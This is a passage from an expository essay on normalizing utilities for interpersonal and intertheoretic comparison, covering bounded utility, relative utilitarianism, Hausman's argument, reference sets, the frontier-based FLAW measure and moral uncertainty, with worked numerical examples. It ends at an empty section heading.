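A natural repair is to cut off the set, normalize, and check how the result changes as the cut-off rises. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of the dollars she receives and Ben's is the number of dollars he receives. A planner has $100 to give to one of them. If the set contains all sums up to N² dollars for each of them, Ann's utility range is N and Ben's is N². If it instead contains sums up to N⁴ dollars for Ann and up to N dollars for Ben, her range is N² and his is N. The table shows both ways of enlarging the set, for N = 100 and N = 1,000.

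| Largest sums in the set | Ann's range | Ben's range | $100 for Ann, normalized | $100 for Ben, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each | 100 | 10,000 | **0.1** | 0.01 |
| $1 million for each | 1,000 | 1 million | **0.01** | 0.0001 |
| $100 million for Ann, $100 for Ben | 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | **1** |
| $1 trillion for Ann, $1,000 for Ben | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 | **0.1** |

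In the first two rows, Ben's weight relative to Ann's is 1/N, which goes to zero as the set grows. In the last two rows, Ann's weight relative to Ben's goes to zero. Both procedures eventually include every sum of money for both people, so the planner can't use the complete set to decide which procedure is right.

Ben still ends up with no influence if both people have the same limit. Equal limits work only if the two ranges grow in proportion. For example, if Ann's utility rose by 3 per dollar and Ben's by 1, equal limits would keep her range at three times his.

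### When rationality requires a limit

The vNM axioms allow unbounded utility. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that the vNM theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and that utility has to be bounded only if the person also maximizes expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many. The textbook example of such a lottery is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible n contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite.

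If Ann's utility has no upper limit, a similar game exists for her whatever she cares about. For each n, some outcome is worth at least 2ⁿ to her, and the game gives her that outcome if the first heads comes on toss n. The game is better for her than any outcome it can produce.

This conflicts with the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's theory, people choose between acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Their choices reveal both their beliefs and their utilities, so the theory doesn't need probabilities to be given. His seventh axiom implies that if one act is at least as good as every outcome a second act can produce, it is at least as good as the second act. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, and gave Savage most of the credit for the argument.

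A short version of the proof uses two St Petersburg games with separate coins, named A and B so that A is at least as good for Ann as B. Slightly raising A's prize for heads on the first toss gives a game that is better than A, and therefore better than B. But B is better than every outcome of the improved game, so by Savage's axiom B must be at least as good as the improved game, which is a contradiction. A parallel argument with ever worse outcomes shows that Ann's utility must also have a lower limit.

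*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first recognizing the need for bounded utility in 1934, and Arrow with proving in 1970 that utility must be bounded both above and below. Arrow had rejected zero-one normalization, but his theorem is one of the results it needs.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, defend axioms about infinite gambles by showing what can happen to people who violate them. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her a ticket for another such game plus $100, and she pays $50 for a ride to make the exchange. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid only $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid,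 so she could have saved the $50 by staying at home. Russell and Isaacs point out that economists use the same kind of argument to defend the ordinary axioms for finite gambles.

Russell and Isaacs, however, require only that there be no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, not that utility be bounded. Maggie meets this condition although she finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and the park better than staying at home. She would give up the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. Her preferences avoid Lin's problems but don't fit on a zero-one scale. If home is 0 and the aquarium is 1, any positive number for the park is too high, and 0 would make the park no better than home. The zero-one rule therefore also needs the vNM continuity axiom, which rules out preferences like Maggie's and which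 Russell and Isaacs regard as a mathematical convenience.

Other writers keep unbounded utility and change the theory. *Utility need not be bounded* attributes the boundedness requirement to the way Savage's axioms treat infinite games, and proposes revised axioms that allow both bounded and unbounded utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the St Petersburg game an infinite number as its expected value, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. This too gives up the axiom against sudden jumps. Russell and Isaacs had already objected to such proposals. They argued that an outcome worth an infinite amount would be better than every prize in the game, and so better than the game itself.

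Even if one of these theories is right about rational choice, it doesn't solve the problem for zero-one normalization. A planner could divide by an infinite range and give Ann an infinitely small weight instead of none, so her preferences would decide between options that Ben ranks equally. But to compare two people with infinite ranges, the planner would need the ratio between those ranges, and the example with N and N² shows that this ratio depends on the order in which the set grows.

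### Relative utilitarianism when people disagree about probabilities

Savage's framework suits relative utilitarianism because it provides the finite utility ranges that the rule requires. Brandl defines utility functions as bounded. Sprumont (2018) does the same in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, and sets the greatest lower bound of utility to zero because there may be no worst outcome.

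The framework also adds a difficulty because people can disagree about how likely the outcomes are. Brandl's rule averages everyone's beliefs, adds their normalized utilities, and ranks acts by the expected total. He contrasts it with a rule by Sprumont that calculates each person's expected normalized utility from their own beliefs and then adds the results.

One of Brandl's examples shows how far the two rules can differ. Suppose Ann and Ben can bet with each other or call the bet off, and each is 90% sure of winning. Each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Calling the bet off is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben.

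| | Bet | Call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Total using each person's own beliefs | **1.8** | 1.7 |
| Total using averaged beliefs | 1 | **1.7** |

With averaged beliefs, Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth only 0.5 to each. Brandl's rule seems better here, because they can't both be right about their chances. But it can overrule a preference everyone shares. If calling the bet off were worth 0.85 to Ann instead of 0.9, both would prefer to bet, and the rule would still reject the bet.

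Sprumont's 2018 article also offers a way to do without the upper anchor. Suppose Ann has disease A and Ben has disease B, and each disease may have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, worth 0, 1/2 and 1 to the patient. Relative utilitarianism is indifferent between developing only a good treatment for A and only a good treatment for B. If an excellent treatment for B proves impossible, the good one becomes Ben's best outcome and its value rises to 1, so the rule favours developing the treatment for B. Sprumont argues that the best possible outcome is often much harder to identify than the worst.

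His alternative sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and multiplies the utilities instead of adding them. Doubling all of Ben's utilities then doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner needs no upper anchor. In principle, this would also allow utilities without an upper limit, at least for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But the product is 0 whenever anyone gets their worst outcome, so the rule ties the two good treatments with each other and with developing no treatment. The planner also has to give up the vNM axioms, as with Nash's bargaining solution.

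### Hausman's argument

Bounded utility has a larger role in Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Hausman wants to refute the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction, and argues as follows:

1. If well-being is preference satisfaction, there is no morally acceptable way to compare the well-being of different people.
2. If there is no morally acceptable way to compare it, utilitarianism and almost all other moral views are untenable.
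3. So either those moral views are untenable or well-being is not preference satisfaction.

Most of the article defends the first premise by going through the kinds of information that preferences might provide. First, if they provide only a ranking, we can tell whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or in between, but we can't compare two people who are both in between. Counting the options above and below each of them doesn't help, because lotteries put infinitely many options on both sides.

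If utility is unbounded in both directions, strengths of preference don't help us compare people, because every option has an infinite distance above and below it. If utility is bounded, Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare them. One of his reasons is that people at the bottom of their rankings equally have no preference satisfied. He also asks us to imagine that Jill's preferences change to match Ira's while her well-being stays the same. If both are at the top of their rankings before and after the change, anyone who had called Jill better off than Ira would have to say that her well-being both changed and stayed the same.

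Hausman's last step is to argue that the zero-one rule gives morally unacceptable results, using objections that others had raised against the rule itself. In one, from the economist Peter Hammond, a modest person gets 90% of the way up their scale with $20,000 a year, while a greedy person needs $2 million to get as far. Bringing both to 90% gives the greedy person a hundred times as much money. John Rawls objected that, under the rule, society should teach people simple desires that are easy to satisfy. James Griffin thought it plainly false that everyone reaches the same highs and lows.

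Hausman accepts that these results are unattractive but attributes them to the theory of well-being. He argues that if utility represents only preference, Griffin has no further scale on which one person's peak could be higher than another's.

A thermometer analogy, which Hausman attributes to Sensat, tests this reply. Suppose chemists have no common temperature scale and give each liquid 0 at its freezing point and 1 at its boiling point. At 20°C, water is at 0.2 and ethanol at about 0.7, although they are equally hot. Hausman answers that ethanol really is "hotter" in the chemists' sense, and that they need a better concept of heat. His answer is consistent, but it shows how much his conclusion depends on defining satisfaction as a position between two end points.

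### Replies to Hausman

Ruth Weintraub's 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, rejects Hausman's arguments that the zero-one rule is the only possible comparison, but doesn't address the rule's unfairness. Weintraub also questions the principle that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because that principle would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. This objection seems strong to me in at least one case, since someone who identifies well-being with pleasure also has to explain how to compare Ira's pleasure with Jill's.

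Even if everyone at the top is equally well off, and everyone at the bottom is too, that is not enough to establish the zero-one rule. The square root of a normalized utility gives the same comparisons at both ends, so Hausman needs a further reason to think that preferences over lotteries measure degrees of satisfaction.

List discusses comparisons of utility as something a person feels, not as preference satisfaction, and likens the problem to translation. Several translations may fit everything a language's speakers say and do, and long-standing conventions settle which one we use. We could settle comparisons of felt utility similarly, by giving certain situations a moral significance or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, also treats comparison as a problem of knowledge, not an impossibility. Neither reply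 defends the preference theory against Hausman, since both allow comparisons that rest on more than preferences.

### Are people's preferences bounded?

Hausman himself doubts that the zero-one rule applies to many actual people. He thinks that few people's preferences even approximate a bounded utility function, and that many people's preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

The usual evidence for bounded utility is how people react to St Petersburg games. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that few people would pay more than $20 to play. This reluctance shows only that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Daniel Bernoulli explained it in 1738 with logarithmic utility, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Menger answered that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize for heads on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ,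 its logarithm is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite again. Menger thought no normal person would stake a fortune on such a game, and concluded that utility must be bounded.

*The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) disputes that conclusion. A player with logarithmic utility would pay any price short of her entire wealth, and many normal people might want to do the same, since even the smallest prize would leave her with a significant gain. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) adds that utility does not need a limit if wealth is limited. This helps the zero-one rule, which needs only finite ranges over its anchor set, but the planner then has to know the limit on wealth.

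Intuitions about enormous prizes may also be unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group offered no more money to save 20,000 birds than another group offered to save 2,000.

Thought experiments give stronger evidence against bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's argument that if utility is bounded, a person would trade a thousand years of happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility however long the person lives. A second case doesn't need that assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, if there were enough years. These preferences imply unbounded utility. They sound reasonable, and Russell and Isaacs agree, but such preferences lead to the same bad choices as Lin's, and Russell and Isaacs say they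 aren't sure what to think.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. With bounded utility, people may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. If Ann values x years of life at 10x/(x + 1) and is sure of 99 years, she will reject any gamble with a 1% risk of getting none, even if the other 99% would bring her a billion years. With unbounded utility, people may give up something excellent for a tiny chance of something better. If Ann values x years at x, she will exchange 99 certain years for a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion years. The third option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* chooses bounded utility as the least bad option in a related trilemma.

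Choices over a limited range of prizes can't show whether a person's utility is bounded or where the bound lies. Suppose Ann has told a researcher how she ranks every lottery over sums up to $1 million. Her answers fit a utility function that rises without limit, and they also fit bounded functions with very different limits. If the limit is twice the utility she gets from $1 million, she has 500 times the weight she would have if it were 1,000 times that utility. So even if all rational preferences are bounded, Ann's answers don't determine her weight, because it depends on her preferences about sums above $1 million.

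## Fixed reference sets and the Pareto frontier

A planner who cannot find out how much Ann values sums above $1 million can end the scale there. If having no money counts as 0 for everyone and having $1 million counts as 1, Ann's answers about the sums in between determine her weight. The fixed reference set is then $0 and $1 million. Normalizing over the Pareto frontier also avoids remote outcomes, by taking the anchors only from options that are not dominated.

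A fixed reference set keeps the weights stable. Suppose again that options a, b and c are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben, and that a and c form the reference set. Ann's range is 10 and Ben's is 5 whatever else becomes available, so b always ranks above a and c. But options outside the set can get values far above 1 or below 0. An option e, worth 1 to Ann and 50 to Ben, gets 0.1 points from Ann and 10 from Ben. Eleven people with Ann's preferences could not outweigh Ben's preference for e over a. When the reference set contains the whole menu, nobody's preference between two options can count for more than one point.

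### Anchors chosen by stipulation

In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura fixed only the bottom of the scale. They assumed an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. As Gonczarowski and Segev explain, their rule ranks options by the product of people's gains over that outcome, so it doesn't need a fixed top. Using the same disaster for everyone also avoids setting Ann's zero at a catastrophe and Ben's at a mild disappointment. But Sprumont points out that the rule covers only problems in which everyone agrees on the worst outcome. If torture is possible, anyone who would rather die than live through decades of it would not agree that everyone's death is the worst outcome.

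In a 2000 article, Uzi Segal takes both anchors from the problem itself. A group can divide an endowment or leave all of it undivided. If people care only about their own shares, getting everything is best for each person and getting nothing is worst. These anchors are easy to identify, but they change with the size of the endowment. Suppose Dana's utility is the square root of the number of coins she gets, and Eli's is proportional to the number he gets. With an endowment of 100 coins, giving Dana 16 coins scores 4/10, or 0.4, and giving Eli 50 coins scores 0.5. With 400 coins, the same gifts score 4/20, or 0.2, and 50/400, or 0.125, so their order reverses.

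Sprumont defines each decision problem by people's preferences and a set of relevant outcomes, which is much smaller than the set of conceivable ones. He ignores the other outcomes for practical reasons, since people's preferences over a vast, unstructured set are hard to find out and such a set contains no natural reference point. In a 2019 article, he combined a set of relevant outcomes with relative utilitarianism.

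### Matching slopes at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber place their fixed point in the middle of the scale. They study the distribution of consumption, where more is always better and no best outcome exists. Their rule gives everyone the same utility and the same marginal utility (the gain in utility from a little more consumption) at a poverty line. The rule is a limiting case of zero-one normalization, in which the two anchors move closer together and the difference between their utilities shrinks in proportion.

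Fleurbaey and Zuber arrive at this rule by criticizing the version that sets the worst outcome at 0 and the poverty line at 1. In the Dana and Eli example, with consumption in place of coins, both have a utility of 0 at no consumption and 1 at the line, but near the line an extra dollar adds only half as much to Dana's utility as to Eli's. A planner who follows this version would rather give the dollar to Eli just above the line than to Dana just below it. Fleurbaey and Zuber find it odd to penalize Dana for being more risk-averse.

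Matching the slopes prevents this. A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so it is higher than the common value when they are below the line and lower when they are above it. An extra dollar therefore counts for more when it goes to someone below the line than to someone above it.

Where the line is set matters a great deal, however. Suppose Dana's utility is the logarithm of her consumption and Eli's is the square root of his, so both are risk-averse, Dana more so. The planner has $60,000 to divide between them. If the planner matches the slopes at a line L, an extra dollar is worth L/x to Dana when she has x dollars, and √(L/y) to Eli when he has y. The total is highest when these two values are equal.

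| Poverty line | Dana gets | Eli gets |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The first three rows illustrate Fleurbaey and Zuber's general result that nobody falls below the line if there is enough for everyone to reach it. In the last row there is not enough, and nobody rises above the line. Moving the line from $10,000 to $80,000 also swaps the two people's shares. Officials could easily disagree about where to set a poverty line between $5,000 and $30,000, though none would set it above what the whole group has.

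Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that this argument presupposes an arbitrary line. They add another, which assumes that risk aversion is a burden, so the more risk-averse of two people with the same consumption should never count as better off. Zero-one normalization from worst to best makes the more risk-averse person count as better off between the end points, because a more sharply curved utility function lies above a flatter one that shares its end points. If the two curves instead touch at one point with the same slope, the more sharply curved one lies below everywhere else. This supports giving the functions the same value and slope at some level of consumption, but any level would have this effect, so the argument does not by itself give a planner a reason to choose $5,000 over $30,000, or the reverse.

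### Who chooses the reference set

Peitler and Schlag object that the axioms of Sprumont's 2019 rule don't determine which outcomes are relevant. Without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the reference set. They add that a planner can't avoid choosing a reference set by using the menu instead. Sprumont's menu consists of acts, such as health policies, while the reference set consists of the outcomes that acts may lead to.

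The arithmetic for Ann and Ben confirms this, since the ratio of their ranges determines whether a, b or c wins. The only limit is unanimity, so no reference set can rank d, which is worth −30 to Ann and 2 to Ben, above b.

The objection is strongest when the planner can choose a new set for each decision. If the planner has to keep the same set, tailoring it to one dispute limits the results available in others. For c to rank above b, Ann's range must be more than three times Ben's. In a later decision where Ann could gain 8 units and Ben would lose 3, Ben's loss would outweigh Ann's gain under the same weights, since 8/3 is less than 3. The planner therefore can't put c above b and also have Ann win the later decision. But this constraint protects people only if the planner chooses the set without knowing which decisions will come up or which will matter most.

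To address arbitrariness, Sprumont adopts the view that a planner should commit to a complete procedure for aggregating preferences before asking people what they prefer, so that the planner can't tailor the procedure to the answers. But this doesn't settle the reference set, because his procedures take the set of relevant outcomes as an input along with the preferences. The planner would have to commit to that set in advance too.

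His product rule leaves less to choose because it uses only each person's worst outcome. But its ranking can still change when somebody adds an outcome that is worse for one person than all the other outcomes. Suppose Dana prefers x and Eli prefers y, and these are the only relevant outcomes. A lottery that gives x with probability p has a product of p(1 − p), which is largest for a fair coin toss. Now add an outcome z, which is Dana's worst and Eli's best. On the new scale, x, y and z are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to Dana and 0, 0.1 and 1 to Eli. The product is 0.09 for y and about 0.05 for the coin toss, so the rule now prefers y for certain to the coin toss. As with zero-one normalization, the person whom the new outcome would hurt loses influence over the choice among the other outcomes.

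Sprumont also describes a mirror image of the rule, meant for dividing burdens, where the best outcome is easier to identify than the worst. It measures everyone's loss from their best outcome and needs no lower anchor. He considers it unattractive because it favours inequality. For example, it picks Dana's favourite for certain over a fair coin toss between x and y.

Peitler and Schlag advise using only the menu or the whole domain. This prevents handpicking outcomes but brings back the problems of those two sets.

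### Taking the anchors from the Pareto frontier

Gonczarowski and Segev let people's preferences pick out the anchors. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the Pareto frontier by discarding all dominated options and lotteries.
2. Find each person's highest and lowest utility on the frontier.
3. Rescale each person's utilities so that these two values become 1 and 0, and average the results across people.
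4. Subtract an option's average from the highest average that any option reaches.

The result is a number for each option that measures how far it falls short of the best one:

loss of x = highest average − average of (u(x) − frontier min) / (frontier max − frontier min)

Ranking options from the smallest Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare (FLAW) to the largest is the same as ranking them from the highest sum of rescaled utilities to the lowest.

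The top of each person's scale is the same as in ordinary zero-one normalization, because at least one of a person's best options is always undominated. Only the bottom can differ, because a person's worst option may be dominated. The scale then starts higher, at the person's worst undominated option or lottery.

With only a, b and c, the frontier method changes nothing because all three are on the frontier. Ann's scale runs from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 5, and b wins with a total of 1.2. The losses, which use averages, are 0 for b and 0.1 for each of the others. If the group adds d, ordinary normalization stretches Ann's range to 40 and c wins. The frontier method excludes d when setting the anchors because b is better for both people, so b still wins and d gets a total of −2.6.

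Gonczarowski and Segev call this property invariance to dominated alternatives, and it answers Arrow's objection to the zero-one rule. They argue that if people's utilities were on a common scale, an option's loss could depend only on its own utilities and those of the best option. Without a common scale, any option on the frontier might be the best one, because each is best under some choice of scales. They conclude that the loss should depend only on preferences about the option and the frontier.

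That seems a good reason to ignore d when asking how far b or c is from the best option, but it is a weaker one when asking how strong Ann's preferences are, because a dominated option can still provide information about their strength.

### The six axioms

The main theorem shows that FLAW is the only measure that satisfies six axioms, up to the choice of a unit:

- Pareto monotonicity: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, x has no greater loss, and if someone also finds it better, x has a smaller loss.
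- Anonymity: swapping people's preferences leaves the losses unchanged.
- Expected inefficiency: the loss of a lottery is the average loss of its options, weighted by their probabilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): removing options doesn't change the difference in loss between any two that remain, provided that each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for that person as before.
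- Population-size stability: if several copies of the same group face the same decision side by side, differences in loss stay as they were for one group.
- Feasibility: some option or lottery has a loss of zero.

The axiom named IIA is about removing options, so it is a weakened form of menu independence. Unlike Arrow's condition, it does not address preferences over options that are off the menu. It is stricter than both conditions in one respect, because it requires preserving the size of the difference between two options as well as their order.

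In the proof, expected inefficiency and Pareto monotonicity make the loss depend on a weighted sum of utilities with a positive weight for each person, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Feasibility then fixes the constant. On a menu with only a and c, swapping Ann's and Ben's preferences has the same effect as swapping the two options' labels, so anonymity requires equal weights on their rescaled utilities. Adding b leaves each person's best option and worst undominated option unchanged, so by IIA the weights stay equal on the larger menu. The full proof links every menu to a standard symmetric one in this way. Population-size stability ensures that groups of different sizes use the same unit.

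No axiom is redundant. Without the expected inefficiency axiom, for example, the planner could average the squares of people's shortfalls from their best options, which would penalize concentrating the losses on a few people. Gonczarowski and Segev accept the criticism that their axiom doesn't account for how losses are distributed, but they think a measure of overall efficiency shouldn't depend on the distribution.

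The choice between their method and relative utilitarianism depends on one detail of IIA. If the axiom refers to each person's worst option overall instead of their worst undominated option, a similar proof leads to a measure that ranks options exactly as relative utilitarianism does. This proof works for any number of people and options, whereas Peitler and Schlag's theorems and Börgers and Choo's theorem require a minimum number of options that grows with the number of people.

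The modified axiom closely resembles Peitler and Schlag's weakened menu independence, under which removing options inside everyone's range must change nothing. Both versions of IIA treat many options as irrelevant, but they disagree about d, because including it changes Ann's worst option and not her worst undominated one. They can also disagree about options inside everyone's range.

### Undominated options still change the weights

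The next table adds one option at a time to a, b and c and normalizes over the frontier. It gives sums, as in relative utilitarianism, so the averages are half as large.

| Added option (worth to Ann, worth to Ben) | Ann's scale | Ben's scale | a | b | c | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 1 | **1.2** | 1 | |
| d (−30, 2) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 1 | **1.2** | 1 | −2.6 |
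| e (1, 50) | 1 to 10 | 0 to 50 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.01 | **1** |
| f (−30, 6) | −30 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 1 | 1.4 | **1.58** | 1 |
| g (5, 5) | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | **1** | 0.8 | 0 | **1** |

Adding e reverses the ranking of a and b. Option e is now Ben's best, so his range grows tenfold and his normalized preference for b over a shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06. Ann's range changes only slightly, to 9, because e dominates c and is now her worst undominated option.

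This reversal is arguably harmless, but only if the group is willing to use lotteries. A lottery with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of e is worth 6.4 to Ann and 20 to Ben, so it dominates b, and the group should not choose b anyway. If the group won't use lotteries, and e turns out to be blocked after the group has set its weights, the choice between a and b matters again.

That reply is not available for option f, which is the same as d except that Ben values it at 6 instead of 2, slightly more than he values c. All four options are undominated, yet f changes the winner from b to c without coming close to winning itself. Ben's tactic of proposing something terrible for Ann therefore still works, as long as he can find a proposal that he likes a little better than c. That may not be hard, since he could propose c with an extra payment from Ann to him, on terms that would ruin her.

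A tiny difference in Ben's preferences can also change the result. If f is worth exactly 5 to him, c dominates f, Ann's range is 10, and b wins by 1.2 to 1. If f is worth 5.01 to him, f joins the frontier, Ann's range jumps to 40, and c wins by about 1.75 to 1.5. Ordinary normalization doesn't produce this jump here, because it counts f in both cases.

Under the frontier method, adding an option inside both people's original ranges can change how the other options rank, which can't happen under relative utilitarianism. Option g is an example. Under relative utilitarianism, it wins with 1.5 and doesn't change the totals for a, b and c. Under the frontier method, it reverses the ranking of a and b. It also ties with a, although g gives Ann half her maximum and Ben all of his, while a gives Ben nothing. This happens because g dominates c, so g becomes the bottom of Ann's scale. The method doesn't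 count how much better g is for her than c, just as it doesn't count how much better c is than d.

Gonczarowski and Segev state that adding options can change an existing option's loss. Their axioms only rule out changes caused by adding dominated options. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on whether disasters that nobody would choose are more likely to mislead the planner than improvements like g that push old options off the frontier.

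### Losses that can be compared

The six axioms are meant to do more than rank options. Many measures produce the ranking of relative utilitarianism, including the shortfall from the highest possible total and that shortfall divided by the number of options. These measures agree on which option is best but not on how the loss in one decision compares with the loss in another. The axioms settle that comparison too, because they determine the measure except for its unit.

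Ratios between losses can be interpreted as probabilities in a lottery. When the options are a, b, c and d, the loss is 0.1 for a and 1.9 for d, so a's loss is 1/19 of d's. The planner is therefore indifferent between a for certain and a lottery with a 1/19 chance of d and an 18/19 chance of b, the best option.

Gonczarowski and Segev use the measure to study how to give n objects to n people without money. Under a common method, random serial dictatorship, people choose in a random order, and each takes their favourite of the remaining objects. They prove that the expected loss is at most the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. They also prove that any method that uses only people's rankings of the objects has, in some cases, a loss of at least 1/2 − 1/n or arbitrarily close to it, so no such method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than about 28%.

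The frontier suits this problem well. If Ann ranks an object last and Ben ranks it first, no undominated allocation gives it to Ann, because they would both gain by swapping. How much she dislikes it then has no effect on her weight. The planner can also find the bottom of her scale without listing every undominated allocation. An algorithm starts at Ann's least favourite object and moves up her ranking until it reaches one for which the others could all be given something they prefer to it. It is much harder to determine whether an arbitrary object could go to her in some undominated allocation, but the planner doesn't need to know that to set the scale.

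### Which options the frontier comes from

Normalizing over the frontier still requires a set of options to construct it from, and the set of all conceivable outcomes is a poor choice. Suppose it contains an outcome in which Ann and Ben both live to 150 in good health, worth 20 to her and 25 to him, and that no outcome is better for either of them. That outcome dominates every outcome that isn't as good for both, so everyone is indifferent over the whole frontier, a case that Gonczarowski and Segev exclude. They also note that if consumption has no upper limit, as in Fleurbaey and Zuber's model, there is no frontier. The method needs a conflict over limited resources, which is usually present among the options on the menu but may be absent from the set of all conceivable outcomes.

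Applying the frontier method to the menu also turns a disputed choice between two options into a majority vote, because neither option dominates the other. The three-way cycle among Ann, Ben and Cleo therefore returns.

Gonczarowski and Segev suggest that their method also fits bargaining, where textbooks for negotiators speak of a "zone of possible agreement". The method starts from the frontier rather than from what happens if the talks fail. Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule instead drops the options that somebody finds worse than no agreement. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both Ann and Ben, this rule drops f, which is on the frontier, and keeps acceptable deals that are dominated and therefore off it. Both methods keep a deal worth 20 to Ann and 0 to Ben, so Ben can still reduce Ann's weight by offering her more than he expects the arbitrator to grant.

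## The same problem when moral theories are weighed against each other

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces the same problem as the planner. Suppose Sophie gives some credence (subjective probability) to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and some to average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. She can quadruple a population by halving its average well-being. This would double the total, so total utilitarianism requires it and average utilitarianism forbids it. To weigh the two verdicts, Sophie has to compare a gain on one theory's scale with a loss on the other's, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the scales.

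An option's "choice-worthiness" according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it under that theory. If a theory's ranking of lotteries obeys the vNM axioms, its choice-worthiness has an arbitrary zero and unit, just as a person's vNM utility does. A common proposal is that Sophie should multiply each theory's choice-worthiness by her credence in that theory, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. A theory with 60% credence then counts like 60 people out of 100 who share the same preferences. But the sum makes sense only if the theories share a scale, and putting them on one by equalizing their ranges again requires choosing an anchor set.

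### Lockhart's principle and Sepielli's objections

The philosopher Ted Lockhart normalizes moral theories over the menu of available actions. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), he proposes the principle of equity among moral theories, under which each theory's best available action counts as equally right, and so does each theory's worst. If a theory rates all the available actions as equally right, Lockhart counts them all as maximally right, which adds the same amount to every action's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) quote his defence of the principle, in which he compares it to counting every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel.

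Andrew Sepielli objected in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that more can be at stake in a decision on one theory than on another. A small lie may be a serious wrong on a Kantian theory and hardly matter on a utilitarian one. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, Lockhart's principle gives both theories a range of 1, so she follows whichever theory she finds more probable.

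Sepielli's later article, *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), adds that the ranking of two actions then depends on which others are available, and that the same two theories compare differently from one situation to the next. Suppose Sophie could also save a million lives, which the Kantian theory rates as highly as telling the truth. Neither theory has changed, but the difference between the lie and the truth shrinks to almost nothing on the utilitarian scale and stays at 1 on the Kantian scale.

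Sepielli also doubts that fairness supports the principle, because one can be unfair to a voter but not to a theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this for theories that are comparable. They reply that where no fact settles how two theories compare, there are no true stakes to misrepresent, and Sophie still needs a way to decide that doesn't favour either theory. They call this aim "equal say".

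Normalizing over the menu can also lead Sophie to a plan that is worse on every theory she considers, much as separate votes on three projects left everyone worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case in which a person has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will favour one of them. Suppose Sophie is in this position, and the argument will raise her credence in the favoured theory to 60%. She will then choose between going up, which is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and going down, which is worth 4 on both.

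With two options, each theory's range becomes 1, so Sophie goes up whichever theory the argument favours. But if the first theory is correct, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so on that theory the plan of going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down is worth 4. The same holds for the second theory. Sophie could avoid the loss by normalizing over whole plans, but Gustafsson rejects this because options she can no longer reach would then affect what she ought to do.

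### All possible options

Sepielli also finds serious flaws in normalizing over all conceivable situations. This version keeps the comparison between theories constant, but many theories have no best possible option. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person always makes the world better, so the range of value is infinite.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise a further problem for a universal list of options. On many theories, an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else is available, so the option has no single value to enter in the list. They propose calculating the range, or another preferred statistic, for each menu Sophie might face, and then averaging over the menus, weighting each by its prior probability, the credence Sophie would give to facing it before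 she had any evidence. Each theory then keeps one scale for all decisions, and a decision can matter more on one theory than on another.

### Why equalize variance

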